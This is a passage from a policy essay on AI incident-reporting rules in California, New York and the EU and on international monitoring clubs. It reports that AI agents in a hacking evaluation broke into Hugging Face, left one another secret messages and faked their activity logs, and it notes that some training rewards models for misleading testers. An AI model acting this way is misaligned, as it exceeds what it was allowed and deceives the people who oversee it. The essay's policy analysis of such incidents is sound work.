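- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage
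- death or injury because people lost control of a model
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial damage was limited, so only the fourth kind could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that the breach met every part of it. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability, not deception, so it probably did not count as a test designed to produce the behaviour. But the agents may simply have used every available means to complete their task, and it was hard to show that one break-in had made a catastrophe materially more likely.

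On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That is much better evidence of deception than the public had in July, and it came from an investigation that OpenAI had chosen to allow. Arnold and Llerena had already criticised the law for requiring a report only once a developer has established that an incident involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe, when officials may need the report to determine whether it did.

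New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so a slow internal inquiry should not delay the report. But the shorter deadline does not apply to incidents outside the law's definition. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, the new office can add reporting duties by regulation, including duties to supply information after an incident, so it may be able to fill some of the gap without another law.

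New York's penalties are small for a large company. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, whereas the EU's maximum rises with a company's turnover. But the state seems to intend to enforce the law. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

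The European duty has uncertain limits too. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare, 2026) that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Developers may be able to avoid reporting because of the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. A legal analysis in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on two models,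 and Arnold and Llerena describe only one of them as unreleased. If the next breach involves only unreleased models, the developer could argue that it has nothing to report, even if the victim suffers the same damage.

The AI Office can also request information from developers, and in August it sent requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Those to OpenAI and Anthropic followed a decision that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. In serious cases the office can also ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market, according to the law firm WSGR. These powers partly make up for a narrow reporting duty, but the office can't ask about an incident until it hears of it. The unit responsible had only 36 people when the powers took effect, The Next Web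 reported.

### What is missing from the record

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, developers, government testers and companies that the agents had attacked. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the news did not come out through them. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

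A reporting threshold based on harm can hide a problem for a long time. Suppose AI agents escape their test environments ten times a year, and each escape has a 5 per cent chance of injuring someone. If developers have to report only injuries, there is a 60 per cent chance that a year will pass without a report, and officials might reasonably conclude that the tests were secure. If developers also had to report near-misses, officials would have ten reports and could act before anyone was hurt.

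A missing report can also leave other incidents undiscovered. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face breach became public, other developers quickly found similar incidents they had not noticed or disclosed. If OpenAI had kept quiet, as California law apparently allowed, its competitors might not have searched their own records.

Different thresholds also make national figures hard to compare. If the EU receives twelve reports in a year and California none, the difference may reflect the two definitions more than the safety of the models. An analyst could not calculate a reliable incident rate by combining the figures.

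Even when a developer files a report, other states and countries may not see it. California's law lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention other states or foreign governments. New York's office has more freedom, since it may send reports to "other governmental entities". Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing them confidentially with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU can share its own reports with countries that sign confidentiality agreements.

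Neither state's freedom-of-information law covers the reports. If a developer reports an incident to California in February 2027, it might therefore first appear in an official summary in January 2028, without the developer's name. The report itself has to include little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. A hospital could not tell from the summary whether it was using the model involved.

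The public knows more about the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI let outsiders investigate, but the terms were restrictive. According to Mission Local, the investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A developer has an obvious reason to rule out those questions, but the answers would be among the most useful findings for other developers.

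GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses, including those in training, testing or internal use. It also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, requiring them to fix the failures, and checking that they have done so. These duties would cost far more than a short report. Arnold and Llerena argue for wider coverage where reporting is "light touch", which implies that a sensible rule might require brief reports on many incidents and full investigations of only a few.

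### Do developers move to lighter rules?

Economists have long worried that companies will move to places with weaker rules, or that governments will weaken their rules to keep them. There is little public evidence that frontier developers have relocated to avoid reporting incidents. Relocating would often achieve little, because the EU's rules apply to any company that sells a model there. A developer that earns 50 a year in a large market will accept a rule that costs it 5 a year. It may leave a small market where it earns only 2 if the same rule applies, so small countries have more reason to worry about developers leaving.

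There is better evidence that companies try to lighten the rules where they already are. New York's original bill covered incidents that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, these could include a model acting without a user's request, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. The bill's wording might well have covered the Hugging Face breach.

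Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it (Ha, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, 2025). Her stated objection was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then brought the law closer to California's. Lobbying and vagueness could both explain the change, since a company may object to a rule because it is vague as well as because it is strict. New York adopted a definition less likely to cover the breach but kept a deadline about one-fifth as long as California's.

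In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill that would have required yearly outside audits. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, but since the breach they have called for a stronger version of the current law. Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, believes it would have covered the incident. He is an interested party, and nobody can test his claim, but outside auditors with a legal mandate would not have had to accept OpenAI's limits on what they could investigate.

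Developers can also avoid a duty without moving or lobbying. If the law applies only to models on the market, a company can keep its most capable model for its own researchers. It may also have good commercial reasons to do this, so avoidance is hard to prove. New York's law does require large developers to provide regular summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. But Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to do a risk assessment badly, or skip it, if a duty depends on it and the law sets no minimum standard.

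### Can a strict rule raise standards elsewhere?

A strict rule in a large market can change what a company does everywhere. This is often called the Brussels effect, after the EU's influence on products sold worldwide. A 2022 GovAI report examined whether the EU's AI rules would have this effect.

Suppose the EU requires a developer to keep detailed logs of what its agents do. The developer could save 1 a year by switching off the logs for customers elsewhere, but maintaining two versions would cost 3. It will therefore keep logs for everyone, and a hospital in Kenya that uses the system will benefit from the EU law.

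Reports are easier to separate by country. A developer that sends an incident report to European regulators saves nothing by sending another to the Kenyan government, and may take on legal risk if it does. A strict European rule is therefore more likely to spread good engineering to other countries than to spread information. Kenya might get a safer model without learning about the incident that led to the improvement.

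Evidence that this is happening with AI is still limited. In 2025 OpenAI argued that companies meeting federal or European standards should count as complying with state safety rules, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. That suggests the company would prefer to follow one standard in several places, but the arrangement would also have exempted it from any stricter state requirements.

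California and New York have accepted part of the idea. Each can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter, but neither state's law allows this for European rules. A strict rule passed by Congress could replace both states' duties without lowering the standard. The White House's October demand for incident reports is a less obvious substitute because it has no stated penalties.

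Copying can also spread a weakness. Illinois uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California and New York, so a developer needs only one test to decide whether to report in all three states. But a breach that falls outside the definition in one state falls outside it in all of them.

### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI could identify the agents that attacked Hugging Face because it was running them. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible. If the agents had run on a downloaded model, its developer would probably have had no records of the attack. Hugging Face could still have reported the damage, but investigators might never have learned who started the agents or which safeguards failed.

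A state faces the same difficulty as the developer. It can inspect a data centre on its own territory, but not every private computer on which a downloaded model might run, and an attacker can use a computer in another country. Downloadable models can be dangerous without being the most capable. According to Matias and Zhang, researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads.

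The state laws are a poor fit for this danger. New York defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the duty to report falls on the developer. A smaller model may fall below that threshold even if someone connects it to tools that let it browse the web and control a computer. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with non-frontier models. Matias and Zhang would give more weight to how much a system can do on its own, which tools it can use and where people use it.

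They also recommend collecting reports from the whole supply chain. The company that rents out the computers may notice unusual traffic, the maker of an application may have logs, and the victim knows what damage occurred. Both states already let members of the public report incidents, although officials are only required to review developers' reports. Wider reporting would bring duplicates and mistakes, and criminals would not report themselves. But when an incident involves a downloaded model, the victim's report may be the only one.

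### What a common standard could cover

Matias and Zhang point out that there are no standards for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports, using a standard classification and a standard set of information. GovAI's recommendations and Arnold and Llerena's suggestions about timing add detail to what countries might agree on.

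| | What countries could share | What each could decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Incidents covered** | Harm and near-misses, including those in training, testing and internal use | Whether to cover other events as well |
| **Who can report** | Developers, hosting companies, business users and victims | Which of them have a legal duty |
| **First report** | A brief notice with the date, the model if known, and what happened | Where to send it |
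| **Later report** | Causes, repairs and remaining uncertainties | When to require an independent investigation |
| **Records** | A minimum set of logs for investigators | Penalties for failing to keep them |

Reporting in two stages would help with the conflict between speed and detail. In the first days after a breach, a developer's security staff should be containing it rather than writing a long account. A short notice could still warn other governments, and the developer could send a fuller report once it understood what had happened.

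The standard would also need to make honest reporting less risky for companies. The European Commission already tells developers that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. GovAI proposes trials of "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. If the protection is too generous, a careless company could escape responsibility by reporting quickly, which is a good reason to try it on a small scale first.

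A shared form would not make every report reliable. Matias and Zhang warn that some training methods reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no dependable way to minimise the problem. A shared form also would not show how often people use downloaded models safely, because a person who runs one at home without incident has nothing to report. Governments could count reported harms from such models but could not calculate how common those harms were relative to use.

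Countries could agree on the form without agreeing on penalties, much as the Network's members have agreed on testing methods. Enforcement would be harder to agree on. The European Commission was nevertheless considering a global AI deal after the American midterm elections, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Who should bear the duties?

A standard that places the same duties on every country may be unfair. Most countries have no frontier developer and did little to create the risks, yet they would need officials to collect reports, experts to interpret them and businesses able to keep logs. The cost of meeting these duties does not shrink in proportion to a country's use of AI. A reporting office that costs 2 million a year would equal 0.02 per cent of an AI market worth 10 billion, but 10 per cent of one worth 20 million.

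The other complaint is about who writes the rules. Blomquist and colleagues say the gap between countries that develop frontier AI and those that mainly use it can leave cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers. They also warn that safety requirements could hold back the use of AI against poverty and prolong old inequalities. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) see unequal development and governance capacity as obstacles to cooperation, and propose a framework centred on the United Nations with more inclusive representation.

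One reply comes from climate law, in the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under the 1992 UN climate convention, all countries should protect the climate, but developed countries should take the lead. The principle applies even to reporting. Developed countries had six months after joining to submit their first reports on emissions and climate policy, while developing countries generally had three years or could wait until funding was available. The least developed countries could choose when to report. Richer countries also committed to paying the agreed full costs of developing countries' reports.

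An AI agreement could work the same way. The United States, China and the EU might have to report serious incidents within days and pay for independent investigations. Kenya might begin with a contact point and a duty to pass on urgent warnings, then take on more as it received money and training. This would answer the complaint about cost but not the one about influence, because a country can be given more time and money and still have no part in writing the rules.

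The counterargument is that exemptions leave weak links, because an attacker needs only one dangerous model from a country that did not require its developer to fix it. The exempt country may suffer too. If its hospitals don't report faults, developers are less likely to discover that their models handle its languages or medical practices badly.

Climate law also shows how exemptions can become outdated. The 1992 convention listed the countries with the heaviest duties, and China was not among them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets only for industrialised countries. China has since become the world's largest emitter. It is also home to the leading developers of downloadable AI models, so an AI agreement that exempted all developing countries would exempt some of the companies whose models most need testing.

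The objection is strong against exempting countries as a group, but weaker against basing each country's duties on its AI activity. Any country, however poor, whose companies train frontier models could have the full duties from the first large training run. A country that only uses AI would have fewer duties and get help meeting them. Kenya would then bear little of the cost, while China and the United States would have the same obligations towards everyone else.

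Downloadable models make even this distinction hard to draw. A small company in a country without a frontier developer could download a capable model, remove its safeguards and publish the result. That takes far less computing than training the model, so a duty that applies only to large training runs would not cover it. Extending the duty to such changes would bring many more countries under the rules, including some that could not enforce them without outside help.

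## Clubs, shared funding and open data

No authority can make every country monitor AI or help pay for the monitoring. But countries that contribute can withhold benefits such as test results, chips or trade from those that don't. Excluding countries from a non-rival good is wasteful, because their use of it would leave no less for others, but the threat of exclusion may persuade more countries to help supply it.

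### How exclusion can raise contributions

The economist James Buchanan explained in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) how many people should share a good that can become crowded. When someone joins a swimming club, the other members pay less but have less room to swim. The club should grow until one more member would add more crowding than the extra fee is worth.

The same reasoning applies to a testing centre that several countries share. Suppose the members split its cost of 60 a year equally. The centre would be worth 20 to each member if there were no queues, but each member's work lowers that value by 1 for all members.

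| Members | Value to each | Cost to each | Net gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 8 | 12 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The best size for the club is eight members. If the centre only published reports, there would be no queue and each new paying member would lower the cost for the rest, so the best club would include every country. Crowding is a reason to limit who can order tests, but not who can read the results.

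Exclusion can also discourage free-riding. In the earlier example of ten developers, a near-miss report cost the developer that filed it 2 and was worth 0.5 to each of the ten. Suppose each developer is in a different country. If nine countries share their reports with everyone, the tenth gains 4.5 by staying silent and only 3 by sharing its own. If only countries that share reports can read them, the tenth gains nothing by staying silent, so it has a reason to share.

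But the threat does harm if some countries stay out anyway. If only six joined, the other four would each miss reports worth 3, a total loss of 12, and excluding them would save the six members almost nothing.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to avoid this loss. Nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of a more stable climate, so he suggested penalizing countries that stay out of a climate club. Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a small tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, a club without penalties achieved very little, but small tariffs could hold together a large club that made deep cuts in emissions. Tariffs also bring in revenue, which makes members more willing to impose them.

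A reporting club could copy this design by letting everyone read the reports and imposing a trade penalty of 2 on countries that file none. The tenth country would gain 3 by joining and 2.5 by staying out, so it would join, and the club would not have to withhold warnings from any country. The penalty would need to be more than 1.5, so it would work only on countries that trade enough with the members to lose that much.

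### Three systems that already share data

Countries have run international monitoring systems for decades. The three in this table differ in who pays and in how they treat countries that don't contribute.

| | Nuclear test monitoring | Weather data | Influenza viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Treaty signatories, by a formula based on UN dues | Each country, for its own stations and satellites | Governments, and since 2011 also manufacturers |
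| **Who sees the data** | All signatories | Everyone, for core data | Laboratories in the network, and manufacturers that accept its terms |
| **What happens to non-contributors** | Signatories in long arrears can lose their vote | They keep access, but their own forecasts suffer | Manufacturers can lose access to samples; countries face no set penalty |

**The nuclear test-ban treaty** of 1996 provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world. The stations pick up vibrations in the ground and sound waves in the sea and air, and some sample the air for radioactive material. Most are working, although the treaty has never come into force because several countries whose ratification is required, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Governments have therefore built a shared monitoring system without a binding ban. The United States has long been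 the largest contributor.

Every signatory has a right to the data, so a small country can check a large one's claims about a suspected test. Signatories originally kept the data largely to themselves, but after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami they agreed to send some of it to tsunami warning centres.

An AI monitoring system could give small countries a similar right to the evidence. Rivals can also cooperate on technical work. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War on ways to verify nuclear tests, which helped them make progress on arms control.

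The comparison fails on detection. The network recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, even though North Korea has never signed the treaty, because an explosion sends out waves that stations in other countries can measure. Instruments abroad can't detect a model deceiving its testers inside a data centre. Outsiders can photograph large data centres from space and test models that are on sale, but they can't observe a near-miss inside a company.

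The World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency, coordinates the exchange of weather data among nearly all countries. Each country pays for its own weather stations. Under a policy adopted in 2021, members must share core data free of charge and without restrictions, but they can attach conditions to other data. An earlier version of this compromise dates from the 1990s, when some European weather services earned money from their data and worried that private companies would resell it.

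Countries that report little weather data still have access to what others share, but a country with few weather stations tends to get worse forecasts for its own territory. This gives even a selfish government some reason to contribute. Many poor countries still can't afford enough stations, so a fund set up in 2021 pays some of them to build and run more. Better measurements from those countries also improve forecasts elsewhere.

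AI incident reports have a similar local benefit. If Kenya reports the mistakes that a medical model makes in Swahili, the developer is more likely to correct them. But a hospital or developer might prefer not to report that a model gave a patient dangerous advice, because the report could embarrass them both. Weather services don't have this problem, since they can measure rain without anyone's permission and the readings don't embarrass anyone.

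**Influenza virus sharing** broke down over who received the benefits. For decades countries sent virus samples free of charge to laboratories linked to the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories selected strains that companies used to make vaccines, which poorer countries often couldn't afford. In 2007 Indonesia, which had one of the highest death tolls from H5N1 bird flu, withheld its samples after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain.

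Other countries needed those samples to track how the virus was changing. After four years of negotiations, WHO's members agreed on new terms for sharing influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic. Together, the manufacturers that use the network pay half of its running costs. A vaccine maker that receives samples also has to promise something in return, such as reserving part of its output for WHO in a pandemic.

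A country that reports AI incidents could have the same complaint as Indonesia. Those reports may help a developer improve a model that the country's hospitals can't afford, or that another government bars them from using. But Indonesia had leverage because it controlled the samples. The Kenyan government has much less leverage, because the developer can often find the fault in its own records or in reports from other countries.

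Another weakness of the influenza agreement is that it covers physical samples but not published genetic sequences, which scientists can now use to develop some vaccines. A company that does this may never need a sample, and so may never have to accept the agreement's terms. Similarly, nobody can charge a developer for using an AI finding that is already public.

### Evidence that governments don't have

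All three systems depend on governments sharing what they or their public laboratories collect, but in AI, companies hold most of the evidence. Komaitis (2026) warns in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that governments may come to depend on companies for the evidence they need to regulate those same companies. A club of governments can't learn about an incident by sharing information if none of its members has any.

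The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September does little to change this. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). American officials could therefore have nothing to pass on to other countries unless the companies also reported under another rule.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against an international inspection system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, because it feared for its trade secrets. AI developers could make the same argument about their training methods.

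The influenza agreement suggests one solution, because it binds companies as well as governments. Manufacturers accept its terms to get the samples they need. Governments have no such samples to offer AI developers, but they can offer public contracts, help against hackers and permission to sell. The EU already uses permission to sell in this way, since developers must comply with the AI Act to sell general-purpose models there.

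Manufacturers' payments could also be a model for **shared funding**. If ten developers paid half of AISI's budget of roughly $80 million, each would pay $4 million on average. A compulsory payment set by a formula would protect the testers' independence better than a donation, because a developer couldn't stop paying after a bad report. But developers might still lobby to lower the rate.

Governments could instead pool their own money to build a joint centre for the most expensive tests. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ITER, a fusion energy project whose partners, including rival powers, share its enormous costs. They also note that ITER is nine years behind schedule and private companies are on track to overtake it. A testing centre would be much simpler to build than a fusion reactor, but even a one-year delay would be serious for an institute that has to test models within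 weeks.

### Four proposals for AI

Several writers have proposed international arrangements for AI, and the United States and China have announced one of their own. These arrangements would supply different parts of the monitoring infrastructure.

| | What it would supply | To whom | What a non-contributor would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certifying countries** | Evaluators' capacity and common rules for pre-release testing | Participating countries | Trade in AI products, and perhaps chips |
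| **An international agency** | Pre-release test results and records of chips | Members, with some results for the public | The most advanced chips |
| **A distributed network** | Evaluation tools, incident reports and local testers | Participating institutes and their countries | Perhaps access to models |
| **The US–China channel** | Urgent incident reports | Two governments | The other side's warnings |

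### Certificates and market access

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country had adopted agreed safety standards and was able to enforce them on its own developers. Participating countries would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

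Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each government supervises its airlines. If the US aviation authority finds that a government falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar all that country's airlines from the United States. Losing access to a large market is enough of a punishment that ICAO doesn't have to impose its own.

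Such a ban can create a free-rider problem. If blocking imports from an uncertified country costs each member 1, every member would prefer to leave the blocking to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A member that let the imports in would then lose its own certificate and, say, trade worth 10. They concede that the arrangement could fail if a country with a large market left, because the remaining members would have less trade to withhold.

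Poor countries could ask the organization to monitor companies for them, while keeping the power to impose penalties themselves. This would save them the cost of building a technical agency, and other countries might trust the results more. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared his inspectors to a lift company, since people have less confidence in a lift if only the building's owner inspects it.

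Countries with frontier developers would inspect those companies themselves, which would make it harder for rivals to learn trade secrets through the organization. The drawback is that the scheme would supply testers and common rules but give outsiders few findings. A Kenyan official might learn from a certificate that the United States had a competent regulator, but not what that regulator had found in a particular model.

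Its penalty would also be harder to apply than in aviation. Airport staff can see which airline a plane belongs to, but a customs officer can't tell whether a shirt's designer used a chatbot from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban on American AI would also hurt many importing countries more than it hurt the United States, so the threat of a ban is more believable against a medium-sized producer.

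### An agency backed by chips

Belfield would build an international agency gradually, starting from the Network. National institutes would test new models, set up secure ways to share data, and agree on common standards through international summits. The agency would later check whether countries and companies followed the standards, and eventually try out audits of data centres. The test results would go to partners in confidence, and probably also to the public with some details removed.

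The plan is based on the IAEA, which sets standards for nuclear facilities and inspects them. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that agreeing on its main model for inspections took more than a decade. The plan would therefore provide shared test results much sooner than international inspectors.

To discourage free-riding, members would sell the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Belfield likens a country that offers weak rules to attract AI developers to a tax haven, calling it a "compute haven". Access to these chips gives members leverage because few companies can make them, and a country that stockpiled them would soon fall behind as newer generations came out. Belfield estimates that the restriction would affect only about one in 400,000 chips.

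A chip registry would help members enforce the rule, and Belfield thinks it could begin with reports from only six companies. Members could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, since a reply from farther away takes longer.

China would probably not belong to the agency. Belfield cites its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American chip controls, and fears of Chinese espionage. Members would then have no right to test Chinese models before release, which would be a large gap. The Network has also moved away from the path Belfield described by turning towards methods of measurement.

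Another limitation of both chip controls and market access is that they mainly put pressure on countries that train AI models or export AI products. A wealthy country that does neither could keep reading AISI's reports without paying, and neither scheme's penalty would harm it much. The two proposals are therefore better at spreading safety rules than at sharing the cost of public findings.

### A network without a centre

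Komaitis would rather connect many institutions than create one with authority over the rest, and uses internet security as an example. After the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, organizations set up their own incident-response teams. In 1990 some of these teams formed an association called FIRST to exchange information across borders.

AI institutes would likewise use common methods and share incident reports. Komaitis writes that an evaluation in London should be comparable with one in Nairobi, and that researchers in Nairobi might notice problems with local languages or public services that others had missed. Komaitis considers independent testing essential but has doubts about the new global institution that the Finnish–Norwegian call asked governments to explore.

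This arrangement could begin with existing institutes, wouldn't need a treaty, and could survive the loss of a member better than a system that depended on one large centre. But a country that used the shared tools and reports without contributing would probably suffer little. Access to models might be an exception, because Komaitis wants institutes to earn accreditation by showing that they can handle frontier systems securely. A country seeking access would have to invest in staff and security first.

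The comparison with internet security is weaker for access to evidence. A bank's response team can study an attack using the bank's own computers and logs. An AI institute often needs records from the developer, which may have little reason to share them with dozens of institutes. The network could spread methods quickly but would still need national laws to obtain much of the evidence.

### A club of two

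The United States and China announced in September 2026 that they would set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both governments' statements, which describe the channel in almost the same words, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

Neither government has explained much about how the channel will work. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. The two countries also plan to exchange testing methods, according to The Straits Times'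 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

In a club of two countries, each can respond directly if the other stops contributing. Suppose each country has one serious incident a year, and sending a warning about it leaves the sender 2 units worse off and the receiver 5 units better off. If both send warnings, each gains 3 units a year. A country that hides an incident avoids losing 2 units that year, but if the other country then stops sending warnings, it loses 5 units in every later year and keeps only the 2 it would have lost by sending its own.

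The weakness is that each government has to notice when the other fails to report an incident. It may never learn about an incident inside a foreign company, or may learn of it only years later. Each government also depends on its own developers to report incidents to it. The channel is therefore more likely to work for an attack that is already spreading across borders, which the other country would discover anyway, than for a near-miss in a laboratory.

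A clear list of incidents that countries agree to report would make it easier to challenge a country that stays silent about one. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of specific events, such as an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. The United States and China could add a similar list for AI.

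Countries other than the United States and China have no right to the warnings. If an American model began attacking hospitals around the world, China might hear about it before Britain or Kenya. The two governments could pass each warning on to everyone with little effort or risk, unless it contained details that would help an attacker.

### Protecting members and outsiders

Clubs can make their members safer while leaving outsiders exposed, for example if criminals turn from banks that can use Mythos to banks that can't. Countries outside the club also have no say in rules that affect them. Trager and colleagues expect a club of like-minded countries to move faster and share more, but warn that other countries may see it as less legitimate and be less willing to follow its standards. Belfield acknowledges a similar complaint about the nuclear treaty that inspired the chip agreement. The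 treaty allows some countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids others to acquire them.

A club can reduce this harm by publishing its findings while restricting access to the models, as with AISI's April report on Mythos. Where full publication would be dangerous, the club could use FIRST's colour labels, which set how far recipients may share information. Red information stays with the people who received it, amber may go to their organization and its clients, green to the wider security community, and clear to anyone. An AI institute could send the details of a flaw to the developer under a red label, warn affected hospitals under amber, and publish a summary labelled clear for everyone else. Any hospital that uses the model should be entitled to the warning, even if its government doesn't belong to the club.

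Outsiders who can read the findings but can't use the model are still less protected than members. The club could narrow this gap by searching widely used software for flaws and sending fixes to the software's makers, but this would take testers' time that members might want for themselves.

Members may also withhold too much, and outsiders can't object to a report they have never heard of. The club could limit this by publishing the title and date of every report and setting a deadline for releasing the findings or explaining why they are still dangerous. Some titles would have to be vague, because a title can reveal a flaw.

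Countries may not want to pay for findings they can get for free. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* proposes "selective incentives", benefits that only contributors receive. Members of a testing club could choose which models and languages it tests first, send staff to train there, and get help with urgent incidents. Kenya might join so that it could ask for tests in Swahili. These benefits would matter less to a wealthy English-speaking country that faces the same dangers as Britain, because Britain's tests already cover most of what it needs to know. Making that country pay might require a penalty like Nordhaus's tariff, which its main trading partners might be unwilling to impose.
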